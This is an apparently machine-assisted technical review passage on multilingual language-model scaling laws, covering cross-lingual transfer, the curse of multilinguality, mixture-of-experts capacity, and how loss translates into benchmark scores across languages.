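In their 2026 conference paper *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning*, Spravil, Houben and Behnke studied a harder kind of transfer. They trained models of 0.4 to 11.2 billion parameters to caption images in English and German, and to translate from English into German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The training data had no captions in the last four languages. To caption an image in Spanish, a model had to combine captioning, which it had learned in English and German, with a language that appeared only in its translation data.

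The loss on Spanish and Chinese captions still fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.15, the same as for English and German captions. The fit was looser, with an R² of 0.87 compared with 0.98 for English and German. The models kept writing in English or German unless the researchers started the caption with a phrase such as "La photo montre". With such a phrase, the largest model's score on a standard captioning measure, averaged over the four languages, rose from 0.9 to 26.6. The smallest model's score rose from 0.8 to 1.7.

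That is weaker evidence that transfer grows with size than it seems, because the two larger models also used a different pretrained language model. That language model was much better at predicting the Spanish and Chinese test text before the experiment began. Spravil and colleagues estimated the effects of size and starting ability separately and found that both mattered, but they had only 16 combinations of model size and training length.

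### Mixed evidence from finished models

Tests of existing models give less consistent results. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which compares answers to the same math problems in 15 languages, found that larger models have a smaller gap between low- and high-resource languages. But size did little or nothing to reduce the disadvantage of languages with very different structures. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models transfer knowledge between languages better, but with diminishing returns. The gains were clear for questions about movies and sports, while scores on music questions were already high in small models.

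*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models such as Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B were more accurate than smaller ones, but that transfer between languages and the consistency of answers across them improved little. Increasing model size did not make knowledge learned in other languages accessible in Yoruba.

These studies measure answers instead of loss, so they don't directly contradict ATLAS. But ATLAS has no directly measured transfer scores for Yoruba, the kind of language that would need transfer most. It's reasonable to expect a larger model to make better use of Spanish data when learning Portuguese. It's still unclear whether a larger model also improves transfer to a low-resource language with few close relatives in the training data.

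### Continuing from a multilingual model or starting afresh

A developer who wants a model for one language can also make use of other languages by starting with a multilingual model and continuing to train it on the target language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared this with training from scratch, using 2-billion-parameter models. Their multilingual model had been trained on 420 languages for 1 trillion tokens, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 1 billion, probably by mistake).

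The continued model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Training from scratch is therefore usually the better choice for runs longer than that. These figures exclude the compute used to train the multilingual model, so they apply to developers who can download one. Building it first would take more compute than all of the later training.

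The crossover suggests that the earlier multilingual training limits the model in some way as well as helping it, perhaps because part of the network remains specialized for other languages. If that training only supplied extra effective data, its advantage would shrink but never become a disadvantage. English reached the crossover soonest, although it had the largest share of the multilingual training, and the researchers offer no clear explanation for the differences between languages.

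Larger models need more training tokens to reach the crossover. The computation needed grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. (The paper prints two different constants for the full formula, so only the exponent is usable.) Since computation is about 6ND, where D is the number of tokens, D grows as N^0.65, and a model four times as large needs about 2.5 times as many tokens. By this scaling, a model with 8 billion parameters would reach the crossover at roughly 350 to 700 billion tokens.

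Most languages don't have that much text. Even at 2 billion parameters, reaching the crossover range would take 18 to 36 passes over the Hindi in MADLAD-400 and about 190 to 370 passes over the Swahili. Longpre's team left repetition out of their formula, so it probably overstates the benefit of training from scratch in these languages. For Swahili, continuing from a multilingual model is probably better at almost any budget.

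## What happens when more languages share one model

A Swahili developer who continues training a multilingual model depends on someone else to build that model and choose how many languages it includes. If the training budget stays the same, each added language leaves less text for the others. Even if the budget grows enough to prevent that, the languages still share the model's parameters. Researchers call the resulting drop in each language's performance the curse of multilinguality. It can clearly raise a language's loss curve, but it's less clear whether it also makes the curve less steep, so that a model with many languages gains less from growing.

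### Early evidence from small models

The term "curse of multilinguality" comes from Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), who introduced XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages. They trained models on five different sets of languages, tested them on tasks in 16 languages, and found that including too many training languages made a model worse in each of the 16.

*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Wu and Dredze (2020) found that multilingual training helped languages with little text. Rust and colleagues (2021) suggested that the curse of multilinguality might just result from tokenizers that handle each language less well in a multilingual model.

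To separate these effects, Chang and colleagues trained 1,989 models on single languages and 8,454 on mixtures, covering 252 languages. Each mixture combined 1 million to 1 billion tokens in a target language with 10 million to 1 billion tokens split equally among ten other languages. Each target language kept the same tokenizer in every model, so worse results couldn't be due to worse tokenization.

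They expressed each result as the amount of text a monolingual model would need to match the multilingual one. They read this amount off a curve of performance against the amount of monolingual training text, which they fitted for every language and model size.

Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages helped target languages with 1 million tokens as much as adding up to 33% more of their own text. For languages with plenty of text, adding other languages consistently hurt performance, in some cases as much as removing over 85% of their own text. In the largest models, adding a billion tokens in similar languages had the same effect as increasing a 1-million-token language's own text by 22%, or cutting a 1-billion-token language's own text by 63%. The added text was more useful when its grammar was similar to the target language's, while shared vocabulary made little further difference.

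These models had at most 45 million parameters. At that size, a billion tokens in the target language is already 22 tokens per parameter, slightly more than the Chinchilla ratio, so there was little spare capacity for another billion in other languages. Every mixture added ten languages, so the experiment shows the effect of adding more text in other languages but not the effect of increasing the number of languages.

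### A scaling law that counts languages

Longpre and colleagues varied the number of languages directly. They trained models on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, giving every language in a mixture the same number of tokens. Together with the runs on one and two languages, these gave them a law for the loss in any one language:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β

K is the number of training languages, and D counts only the tokens in the language being measured. With one language, K^φ and K^ψ both equal 1, so the law reduces to Chinchilla's formula. The floor, L∞, doesn't depend on K, so the law avoids the permanent penalty in He and colleagues' family law.

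The fitted φ is positive (0.11), so adding languages increases the size term, the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, as if each language had fewer parameters to itself. The fitted ψ is negative (−0.04), so a language with a given amount of its own text has a smaller data term when the model trains on more languages, which is evidence of cross-lingual transfer. Going from one language to 50 raises the size term by 54% and lowers the data term by 14%.

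That benefit assumes each language keeps all its text. If the total budget is fixed instead, each language gets D_total/K tokens, and the data term becomes

B × K^(β + ψ)/D_total^β

The exponent on K is now positive because β is larger than 0.04. Adding languages then raises both terms, which makes the curse of multilinguality look much worse.

A negative ψ is consistent with the transfer scores, most of which were below zero. Those scores compared models of the same size, so they combined the benefit of text in another language with the cost of sharing parameters. The law estimates the two effects separately.

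The fit is reasonably good, with an R² of at least 0.87 on all the languages together and above 0.8 for each of eight languages. But the mixtures differ in more than K, the number of languages. The four-language mixtures contain only languages such as German, Hindi and Chinese, while the 50-language mixture also includes Bambara, Ewe, Guarani and Samoan. Some of the apparent effect of K could therefore come from which languages are in the mixture.

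Equal shares also mean a lot of repeated text, which the law doesn't account for. In a run of 25 billion tokens, each of the 50 languages gets 500 million, about five times the Yoruba text that Sedova and colleagues took from FineWeb2.

### The price of four times as many languages

Suppose a developer wants to cover r times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. The size term stays the same if

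(rK)^φ/N′^α = K^φ/N^α, which gives N′/N = r^(φ/α)

where N′ is the new model size. Doing the same for the data term gives the change in tokens per language:

D′/D = r^(ψ/β)

There are r times as many languages, so the total number of tokens grows by r^(1 + ψ/β). Training computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by total tokens, so

C′/C = r^(1 + φ/α + ψ/β)

If the original model was compute-optimal, keeping each term constant also keeps the loss constant with the least compute. In a compute-optimal model, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in tokens, so α times the size term equals β times the data term. This condition fixes the ratio of the two terms and the target loss fixes their sum, so both terms must return to their original values.

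In the compute formula, the fitted exponent on r, the factor by which the number of languages grows, is 0.97. Longpre and colleagues calculate that supporting four times as many languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which multiply to about 3.8 times the compute. Each language gets 32% fewer tokens than before, because 2.74 times the tokens are split among four times as many languages.

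The other rows of the next table follow from the same formulas:

| Increase in languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Training computation | Text per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 17% less |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.74 times | 3.8 times | 32% less |
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 5.3 times | 9.3 times | 47% less |
| 50 times | 2.6 times | 17 times | 44 times | 66% less |

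By this estimate, training one model for 40 languages takes slightly less computation than training four separate models for ten languages each. The single model also has far fewer parameters than the four combined, but each query takes 1.4 times as much computation as a query to one of the smaller models. Most of the extra computation needed to train it, compared with one ten-language model, comes from the text for the new languages, and only a modest part comes from competition for parameters.

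The saving in text is the least certain part. Longpre and colleagues don't publish the values of α and β for this law, but the case with four times as many languages implies that they are about 0.45 and 0.15. That β is much lower than the 0.37 in the refit of Chinchilla's formula, and because the law divides ψ by β, a small β makes the saving look large. If β were twice as big and nothing else changed, quadrupling the number of languages would reduce the text needed for each by only 17%, and computation would rise by a factor of 4.6 instead of 3.8. The last row of the table, where each language needs only a third of its earlier text, deserves particular caution.

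### Adding capacity with experts

If the curse of multilinguality comes from a shortage of parameters, adding parameters should reduce it. In an ordinary (dense) model, this means more computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by storing several versions of a block of its network, called experts, and sending each token through only some of them.

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* tests whether experts make it easier to add languages. The researchers trained 64 configurations, combining four model sizes, four numbers of experts (1, 4, 16 and 32) and four sets of languages (1, 12, 50 and 200). A model with one expert is a dense model. Each token uses one expert per layer, so the models have between 93 million and 590 million active parameters (those that process a given token). With 32 experts, the largest model has 9.7 billion parameters in total.

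The main test compares the same languages in a smaller and a larger mixture, with each language trained on the same number of tokens in both. The next table shows how much the loss rises when the mixture grows. Negative numbers mean the larger mixture did better.

| Experts | 1 to 12 languages | 12 to 50 languages | 50 to 200 languages | 12 to 200 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
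| 4 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.007 | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.042 | −0.003 | −0.005 | 0.014 |

Going from 12 to 200 languages raises a dense model's loss by 0.080, so it gives the correct token about 8% less probability on average. With 32 experts, the loss rises by 0.014, an 83% smaller increase. The columns don't add up exactly because they compare different languages over different ranges of training. The column for 1 to 12 languages covers only English, where the loss still rises by 0.042 with 32 experts.

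The reduction is fairly robust. Repeating the comparison at one model size with three random seeds gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%. Two other choices of 12 languages gave reductions of 77% and 93%.

Languages with little text gain the most from a broad mixture. When the mixture grows from 50 to 200 languages, a dense model's loss rises by 0.046 on high-resource languages and 0.022 on low-resource ones. In a model with 32 experts, the loss rises by 0.006 on high-resource languages but falls by 0.018 on low-resource ones.

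The curse of multilinguality also depends on how long training lasts. In models with 190 million active parameters and 16 or 32 experts, the 200-language mixture gave a lower loss than the 12-language mixture after 2 billion tokens, but a higher loss after 4 billion or more, across all three seeds. This reversal fits the signs of φ and ψ in the ATLAS law. Competition for parameters matters more once the data term has shrunk, as with the transfer scores, which also fell during training.

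Part of the early advantage may simply come from more training. English makes up 19.4% of the 12-language mixture but 5.7% of the 200-language one, so a model trained on the larger mixture needs 3.4 times as much training in total to reach the same amount of English. It has therefore taken many more training steps by the point of comparison.

It's not clear what the experts do differently when a model covers more languages. The researchers found no consistent connection between the lower loss and how strongly experts specialized by language. Their scaling law predicted held-out runs about as well when φ and ψ didn't depend on the number of experts as when they did. Experts may simply shrink the size term, which would also shrink the extra loss from adding languages.

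Supporting more languages also changes how to divide a fixed amount of storage. One experiment with room for 400 million parameters compared a model with 93 million active parameters and 16 experts to one with 190 million active parameters and 4 experts. The model with more active parameters overtakes the other with enough training, but this takes 1.6 times as much computation with 200 languages as with 12.

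Adding experts increases the GPU-hours needed for training, but the usual estimate of computation misses this because it counts only active parameters. Models with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours to train as comparable dense models. The researchers say that tuning the software for the hardware could reduce this difference.

### When the average recovers but a language doesn't

A scaling law for the average loss can hide what happens to individual languages. The researchers behind *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* took a 50-language model with 190 million active parameters and 32 experts, then calculated how much more computation a 200-language version would need to be as good. The answer depends on what counts as being as good:

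| Goal for the original 50 languages | Training computation |
|---|---|
| The same amount of text in each language | 1.75 times |
| The same average loss | 1.92 times |
| No higher loss in any language | 2.32 times |

Restoring average performance takes about 10% more computation than restoring the amount of text. At that point, 32 of the 50 languages still perform worse than before, including both high-resource and low-resource languages. Preventing losses in all 50 takes 33% more computation than restoring the amount of text, although a better configuration might require less.

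All three figures are well below the ATLAS estimate of 3.8 times the computation for four times as many languages. The main reason is probably that the studies divide up the text differently. The ATLAS law assumes that every new language gets as much text as the old ones. In the mixture-of-experts study, a language's share is proportional to its available text raised to the power 0.3, so most of the 150 added languages, which have little text, get small shares. The goals in the table also cover only the original 50 languages and set no minimum quality for the new ones.

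### Whether more languages flatten the curve

In the ATLAS law, training on K languages multiplies the size term's coefficient, A, by K^φ and leaves its exponent, α, unchanged. Doubling the model therefore shrinks the size term by the same fraction whether the model covers one language or 50. At every scale, covering 50 languages raises the size term as much as cutting the model to about 39% of its parameters. Translation models showed a similar result, in which a language pair's share of the training examples determined its effective number of parameters.

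The ATLAS law assumes that the exponent α doesn't change with K. Longpre and colleagues tried several formulas and chose this one because it fitted well, was easy to interpret and kept the form of Chinchilla's law. They don't report testing that assumption.

The law in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* lets it change:

α(E, K) = α(E) + γ × g(K)

Here E is the number of experts, and g(K) rises with the logarithm of the number of languages. In the fit, g(K) is 0 for up to 12 languages and 1 for 200, so γ is the difference between the exponents at 12 and 200 languages. Models with many languages would gain less from growing if γ were negative and more if it were positive.

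The paper doesn't give the fitted value of γ, even in its appendix, and refers readers to the code for all the fitted coefficients. Its published results therefore don't show whether more languages make the curve flatter or steeper.

The published comparisons don't show that γ is necessary either, because none of them removes only γ. The closest comparison moves the effect of language coverage from the exponent for model size to the exponent for text, which raises the average prediction error only from 0.0333 to 0.0339. If adding languages clearly changed the returns to model size, the error should have risen more. The models also span only a sixfold range of active parameters, and each language has its own fitted floor, so a small change in the exponent would be hard to distinguish from a change in the floor. For now, γ is better seen as extra flexibility that may help the fit than as evidence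 of a different slope.

The ATLAS law did badly in the same study's hardest test of language coverage. The researchers refitted it to their models with 1, 12 and 50 languages and used it to predict the loss with 200. Its typical error was 0.63, compared with 0.045 for their own law and 0.10 for Chinchilla's formula, which doesn't include the number of languages.

This result may be weaker evidence against the ATLAS law than it seems, because the test may have been unfair to it. The researchers say they fitted their baseline laws to each language separately. Of the 50 languages in this test, 38 appear in the fitting data only in the 50-language mixture. K never changes in the data for those languages, so a fit to any one of them can't estimate φ or ψ. The test does show that it's risky to use the law for far more languages than it was fitted on.

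### Whether the number of languages is to blame

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* argues that adding languages is not harmful in itself. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and divided the rest among 25 to 400 languages. When they gave each language a share proportional to its available text, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. They attribute the "curse of multilinguality" to limited model capacity and to mixtures that overweight noisy text in low-resource languages.

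The result shows that a model can cover 400 languages with almost no loss in English performance, but the experiment's design makes this easier. The researchers added languages in order, from most text to least. When each language's share of the training data is proportional to how much text it has, the last few hundred languages get so little that adding them barely changes what the model trains on.

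With another mixture, which gave smaller languages a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400, although the amount of English stayed the same. This small increase is consistent with competition for parameters, but it could also come from the lower quality of the added text, since the experiment doesn't vary quality and quantity separately.

The disagreement with Longpre and colleagues is narrower than it first appears, because both groups see limited capacity as a cause. But K^φ counts every language equally, whether it supplies half the training text or a thousandth of it. A law for realistic mixtures would probably need to weight languages by how much text they contribute, and perhaps by the quality of that text.

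The same researchers tested whether introducing languages gradually reduces interference. They compared training on all the languages from the start with three schedules that began with English alone or with English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Each time new languages were added, the loss in the earlier ones rose and then recovered. By the end, the average loss in the remaining languages was about the same under every schedule. English did better under some schedules, but mainly because they included more English text.

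Pixel language models provide evidence that limited model capacity contributes to the loss in performance when languages are added. These models process text as images, so they have no vocabulary to divide among languages. Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, trained models with 86 million parameters on 4, 8 and 16 languages. They increased the total training so that each language kept the same amount of data and computation. Performance in the four original languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) still fell on all five benchmarks when the number of languages rose from 4 to 16.

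Neither poorer tokenization nor a shortage of text can explain that fall. The kind of language added also made little difference. One eight-language model added four more languages in the Latin script and the other added four in new scripts, but the two performed about equally in the original languages on four of the five benchmarks.

When enlarged to 307 million parameters, the 16-language model beat the smaller four-language model on every benchmark. Kesen and colleagues didn't train a four-language model at the larger size, so their results show that extra capacity can offset the curse of multilinguality, but not that extra capacity removes it. They also used larger batches and higher learning rates for the models with more languages, which may have affected the comparison.

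Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) also argue mathematically, in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, that one part of a multilingual model needs very little extra capacity. That part is the structure of its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They define an ideal multilingual embedding space by three properties. First, within each language, the same concepts are close together as in a good single-language space. Second, every concept is closer to its translations than to any other concept in any language. Third, no two entries sit at the same point, which rules out the trivial solution of giving all translations identical embeddings.

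Their proof builds such a space by attaching a short language vector to each concept's vector. If the concept vectors have length 1 and the language vectors have length r, the similarity between two entries is

(similarity of the concepts + r² × similarity of the languages)/(1 + r²)

Within one language, the language part is the same for every pair of concepts, so it doesn't change which pairs are closest. For translations to stay closest across languages, the language vectors must be similar enough. For example, if r is 1 and no two different concepts have a similarity above 0.9, translations stay closest whenever every pair of language vectors has a similarity above 0.9.

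The number of language vectors that fit within such limits grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, and that no other construction could avoid logarithmic growth.

This is compatible with a positive φ. The proof concerns only whether a good arrangement of embeddings exists, and training may not find one. The proof assumes that all languages share one set of concepts, but to predict text, a model must also learn each language's words, spelling and grammar. That takes additional parameters not included in the proof.

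Bafna and colleagues trained small models on up to 100 languages in eight setups. The setups differed in whether the total training text grew with the number of languages, how the researchers divided that text, and whether they tested all the training languages or a fixed group. The "curse of multilinguality" appeared in four setups, where the embeddings got worse on every measure. In the other four, the embeddings stayed stable or improved on at least one measure, and the languages tested generally kept more of their text. Bafna and colleagues recommend that researchers state these choices, because studies that all refer to the curse may be measuring different things.

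## How loss turns into test scores

The laws in the previous sections predict loss, but people usually choose between models by their test scores. As models grow and loss falls steadily, the score on a typical test stays near the level of guessing at first, climbs steeply over a middle range of sizes and flattens as it nears a ceiling. Models of the same size can therefore score very differently in two languages, even when the loss curves for those languages are parallel.

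### Why scores bend

On a multiple-choice test, researchers usually count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. A lower loss raises the score only if it makes the correct option more probable than every wrong one. A weak model's probabilities have little to do with which option is correct, so it gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by chance. As the model improves, the correct option comes close to being the most probable on many questions at once, and a small further improvement is then enough to get many of them right. Near the maximum score, the only questions the model still gets wrong are hard or faulty.

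Problems with several steps bend the curve further, because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. If a solution takes ten steps and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves 3% of the problems. At 80% it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

There is some evidence of this build-up across languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* followed solutions to math problems from picking out the numbers in the question to the final answer. At every stage, models did better in languages with more web text, but the effect was 2.4 times as large for the final answer as for the first stage (measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Some of the lost marks had little to do with arithmetic. Models put their answer in the required format 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% of the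 time in Marathi, and the scoring program counted any answer it couldn't find as wrong.

### Two ways to predict a score

The usual method has two steps. A scaling law first predicts the loss of a larger model, either on ordinary text or on the correct answers to the test. A second formula, fitted to smaller models, then converts that loss into accuracy. One common choice is an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

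Here b is the score expected from random guessing, a is the distance from that score to the curve's ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Meta used this kind of method for Llama 3.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from training computation, C:

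−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, and A and α are constants for each test, different from those in the loss formulas. For multiple-choice tests, (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random) replaces Q to remove the guessing floor, so 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 0.5. The formula gives an S-shaped curve when computation is on a logarithmic axis. The curve is steepest about 37% of the way from floor to ceiling, and it approaches the ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor.

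Krajewski and colleagues tested the direct method with 130 training runs on models of up to 17 billion parameters. When fitted to the smaller budgets, it predicted accuracy at budgets up to 6.7 times larger with an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to errors in the first step that grow in the second. The two-step formulas also fitted the smaller runs less well on average, so this may not be the whole explanation. The 2.0% figure also looks optimistic, because in another of their comparisons, which covered all twelve tests, the direct method's average error was 4.7%, with 9.7% on math problems and 13.4% on one of the coding tests.

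All twelve tests were in English or programming languages, and two of the method's conditions would be hard to meet in other languages. The researchers excluded runs that scored less than five points above guessing as too noisy. In a language with little text, that could rule out most of the models one could train. The curve also depends on what the training text is about. Models trained on C4, a general English web collection, stayed at chance on the code and math tests. Models trained on a language whose web pages contain little math could have a similar problem, even if their loss on ordinary text is low.

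### How a constant delay changes the gap

As with loss, if two languages share α in the direct formula and differ only in A, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's computation to reach any given score. With computation on a logarithmic axis, the curve for the language that needs more has the same shape but lies further to the right. The following invented example shows how misleading the gap between two such curves can be.

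Take a four-option test and let the score in each language follow

score = 25 + 75/(1 + e^(−3 log₁₀(N/M)))

where N is the number of parameters and M is the size at which the score is halfway between guessing and perfect. M is 1 billion for English and 4 billion for the other language. The slope of 3 per tenfold increase in size is the same for both.

| Parameters | English score | Other language's score | Gap in points |
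|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 28.6% | 25.6% | 3 |
| 1 billion | 62.5% | 35.6% | 27 |
| 2 billion | 78.4% | 46.6% | 32 |
| 10 billion | 96.4% | 82.6% | 14 |
| 100 billion | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1 |

At every size, the other language needs a model four times as large to match the English score. But the gap in scores grows from 3 points to 32 between 0.1 and 2 billion parameters, then almost disappears by 100 billion. A researcher who tests only the smaller models may conclude that scale favors English, and one who tests only the larger models may conclude that scale closes the gap. The ratio of error rates rises even as the gap in scores shrinks, with the other language having 1.7 times as many wrong answers as English at 1 billion parameters and six times as many at 100 billion.

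Comparing scores in log-odds avoids the confusion. Once the guessing floor is removed, the two languages differ by 1.8 at every size in the table. The comparison works poorly near the ends of the curve, where a few questions can change the log-odds a lot.

A modest difference in loss is enough to produce a delay like this. If the two languages differ only in the size term, and its exponent is 0.35, a fourfold delay means that the term is 62% larger in the other language. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* estimates a similar delay, roughly threefold, for Marathi, where a 32-billion-parameter model performs like a 10-billion-parameter model in English.

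### Matching loss to accuracy in several languages

Cao and colleagues, who proposed ShapleyLaw, checked the second step of the two-step method in six languages. They took models with 1.46 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in various language mixtures, and compared each model's loss in a language with its accuracy there. The tests were HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation from four), XStoryCloze (choosing between two endings to a story) and XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to). They fitted a line for each combination of test and language:

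accuracy = a × e^(−loss) + b

The term e^(−loss) is roughly the probability the model typically gives the right token. The fit was good in nine of the ten combinations of language and benchmark, with R² ranging from 0.864 for French HellaSwag to 0.996 for English HellaSwag. For Japanese XWinograd, R² was only 0.675.

So loss is a useful guide to accuracy in most of these languages, but the experiment doesn't show how scores change with model size, since all the models in these fits were the same size. It also covers too narrow a range of losses to show the S-shape. For English HellaSwag, a straight line in the raw loss fitted almost as well (0.994). The published line can't hold much beyond the tested range, because it predicts scores worse than guessing when the loss is above 3.3 and scores above the maximum when the loss is below 1.5.

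Each language also needed its own a and b, so a developer can't use a line fitted to English for Croatian. Some of the difference between languages must come from the tokenizer.

Optimizing for accuracy instead of loss can greatly change the best training mixture. For the highest average HellaSwag score in five languages, ShapleyLaw recommended 95.7% English, 4% Croatian and 0.1% each of German, French and Spanish. When Cao and colleagues used it to minimize total loss over ten languages, it gave English only 26%. Much of this difference is probably because e^(−loss) rises faster as loss falls, so a language that the model already predicts well gains more accuracy from a further drop in loss. The English-heavy mixture would be a poor choice for anyone who needs the model to work in German, and its average score was 35.6%, barely ahead of two mixtures based on the natural shares of web text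 (35.5% and 35.4%) and not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

### When a lower loss doesn't raise the score

Extra experts shrink the rise in loss when a model goes from 12 to 200 languages, and *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* tests whether they also help on 14 outside benchmarks. These comparisons hold the total training text fixed, so each language gets less text in the larger mixture, and the figures aren't comparable with the earlier 83% reduction.

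Using 32 experts also reduced the rise in loss on other text, by 22% to 57% on FLORES and 20% to 62% on NTREX, depending on model size. On MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, adding experts raised accuracy more with 200 languages than with 12. On HellaSwag and XStoryCloze, the gains were smaller with 200 languages than with 12 for all four model sizes. Results on the other tests were mixed.

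The researchers conclude that the effect on accuracy depends on the task. The S-shaped curve could explain much of the difference. On MultiBLiMP, the smallest 12-language model already scored 91.0% with one expert, which left little room to improve, and 32 experts raised it to 93.0%. The 200-language model started lower on the curve and rose from 82.0% to 85.2%. (These averages cover each model's own languages, but the direction was the same on shared languages.)

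On XStoryCloze, where guessing gives 50%, the 200-language models score only slightly above chance. With 190 million active parameters, going from one expert to 32 lowered their average from 56.1% to 55.8%, while the 12-language model improved from 57.1% to 58.3%. Global MMLU, a four-option exam in many languages, is even less informative. Guessing gives 25%, and the smallest 200-language models scored about 25.6% however many experts they had. Scores this close to chance can't show whether a lower loss will eventually help, so they are weak evidence against the loss result.

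### Abilities that seem to emerge late

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly beyond some scale. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the choice of measure, because accuracy can jump while the underlying loss falls smoothly.

The same argument applies to claims that an ability emerges later in another language. In the invented example, a model with 300 million parameters scores 38% in English and 27% in the other language. On a test with 250 questions, 27% is indistinguishable from guessing. The ability seems to have emerged in English but not in the other language, although the two curves differ only by a fourfold delay.

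*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that the choice of measure may not explain every sudden jump in test scores. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on text that was four parts English to one part Chinese, and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the same math problems, scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. On the two exam sets, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which can change smoothly. Another smooth measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score doesn't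 always mean better performance on the task.

Their loss is an average over both languages, so the shared threshold means scores on the English and Chinese tests rose above chance at about the same point in training. Chinese showed no obvious delay, even with only a fifth of the text. But the researchers saved the models only about every 43 billion tokens, so they could have missed a short delay.

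A loss threshold also implies a size threshold. With plenty of text, a model reaches a loss of L\* when

N = [A/(L\* − E)]^(1/α)

A language with a larger A therefore needs a larger model. If a shortage of text keeps its loss above L\*, the ability won't appear at any model size. The value of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokenizer that Du's team used.

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) made an early claim that multilingual reasoning is an emergent ability. It introduced MGSM, 250 grade-school math problems that professional translators put into ten languages. The claim was based on Google's PaLM, which solved few of the problems until it reached 62 billion parameters. But PaLM came in only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so if one language needed a model four times as large as another did, the results could easily miss the difference.

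The largest PaLM solved 62.4% of the problems in English, 52.8% in Thai and 35.2% in Swahili when it wrote out its reasoning in the language of the question. Swahili made up 0.005% of the model's training text. Reasoning in English raised the Swahili score to 44.4% with no change to the model or its pretraining loss. Translating the questions into English first gave the best average across languages, 55%.

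*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) corrected errors in this test's questions and in the program that reads the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored between 98% and 100% in all 11 languages. Before the corrections, GPT-5 had scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Allowing for French number formats, such as 2.000 for two thousand, added 10 points to its French score, and fixing the questions added another 8.4. Errors like these lower the maximum possible score in one language, creating a gap that scaling cannot close.

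Smaller models still had gaps between languages after the corrections. The open model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. Harder tests also still show differences among the strongest models, and *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) found the clearest differences in the hardest low-resource languages.

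## Whether the gap to English closes as models grow

In most of the model families tested, larger models have a smaller gap to English. It is harder to tell how much of the narrowing comes from size, because faulty translations, strict answer formats and scores near chance can all create a trend or hide one. In two sets of results, the gap seemed to widen with model size but narrowed when the scoring was improved.

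### A scaling law for the gap

One option is to fit a scaling law to the gap itself. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, assume that the loss on each test set falls as a power of the training computation, C:

L = A × C^(−β)

Dividing the loss on one test set by the loss on a baseline gives what they call a relative scaling law:

L_test / L_baseline = g × C^(β_baseline − β_test)

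The constant g is the ratio of the two values of A. If loss falls faster on the test set than on the baseline, the exponent is negative, and a ratio above 1 shrinks toward 1. If it falls more slowly, the exponent is positive and the gap widens.

The researchers trained 255 models on three datasets, using 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model. The largest budget is enough to train a model of about 0.9 billion parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. With one of the datasets, the loss on science and math exam questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over that range, while the predicted loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of humanities loss to science and math loss therefore fell from 1.29 to 1.03, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Gaps between exam subjects also shrank with the other two datasets.

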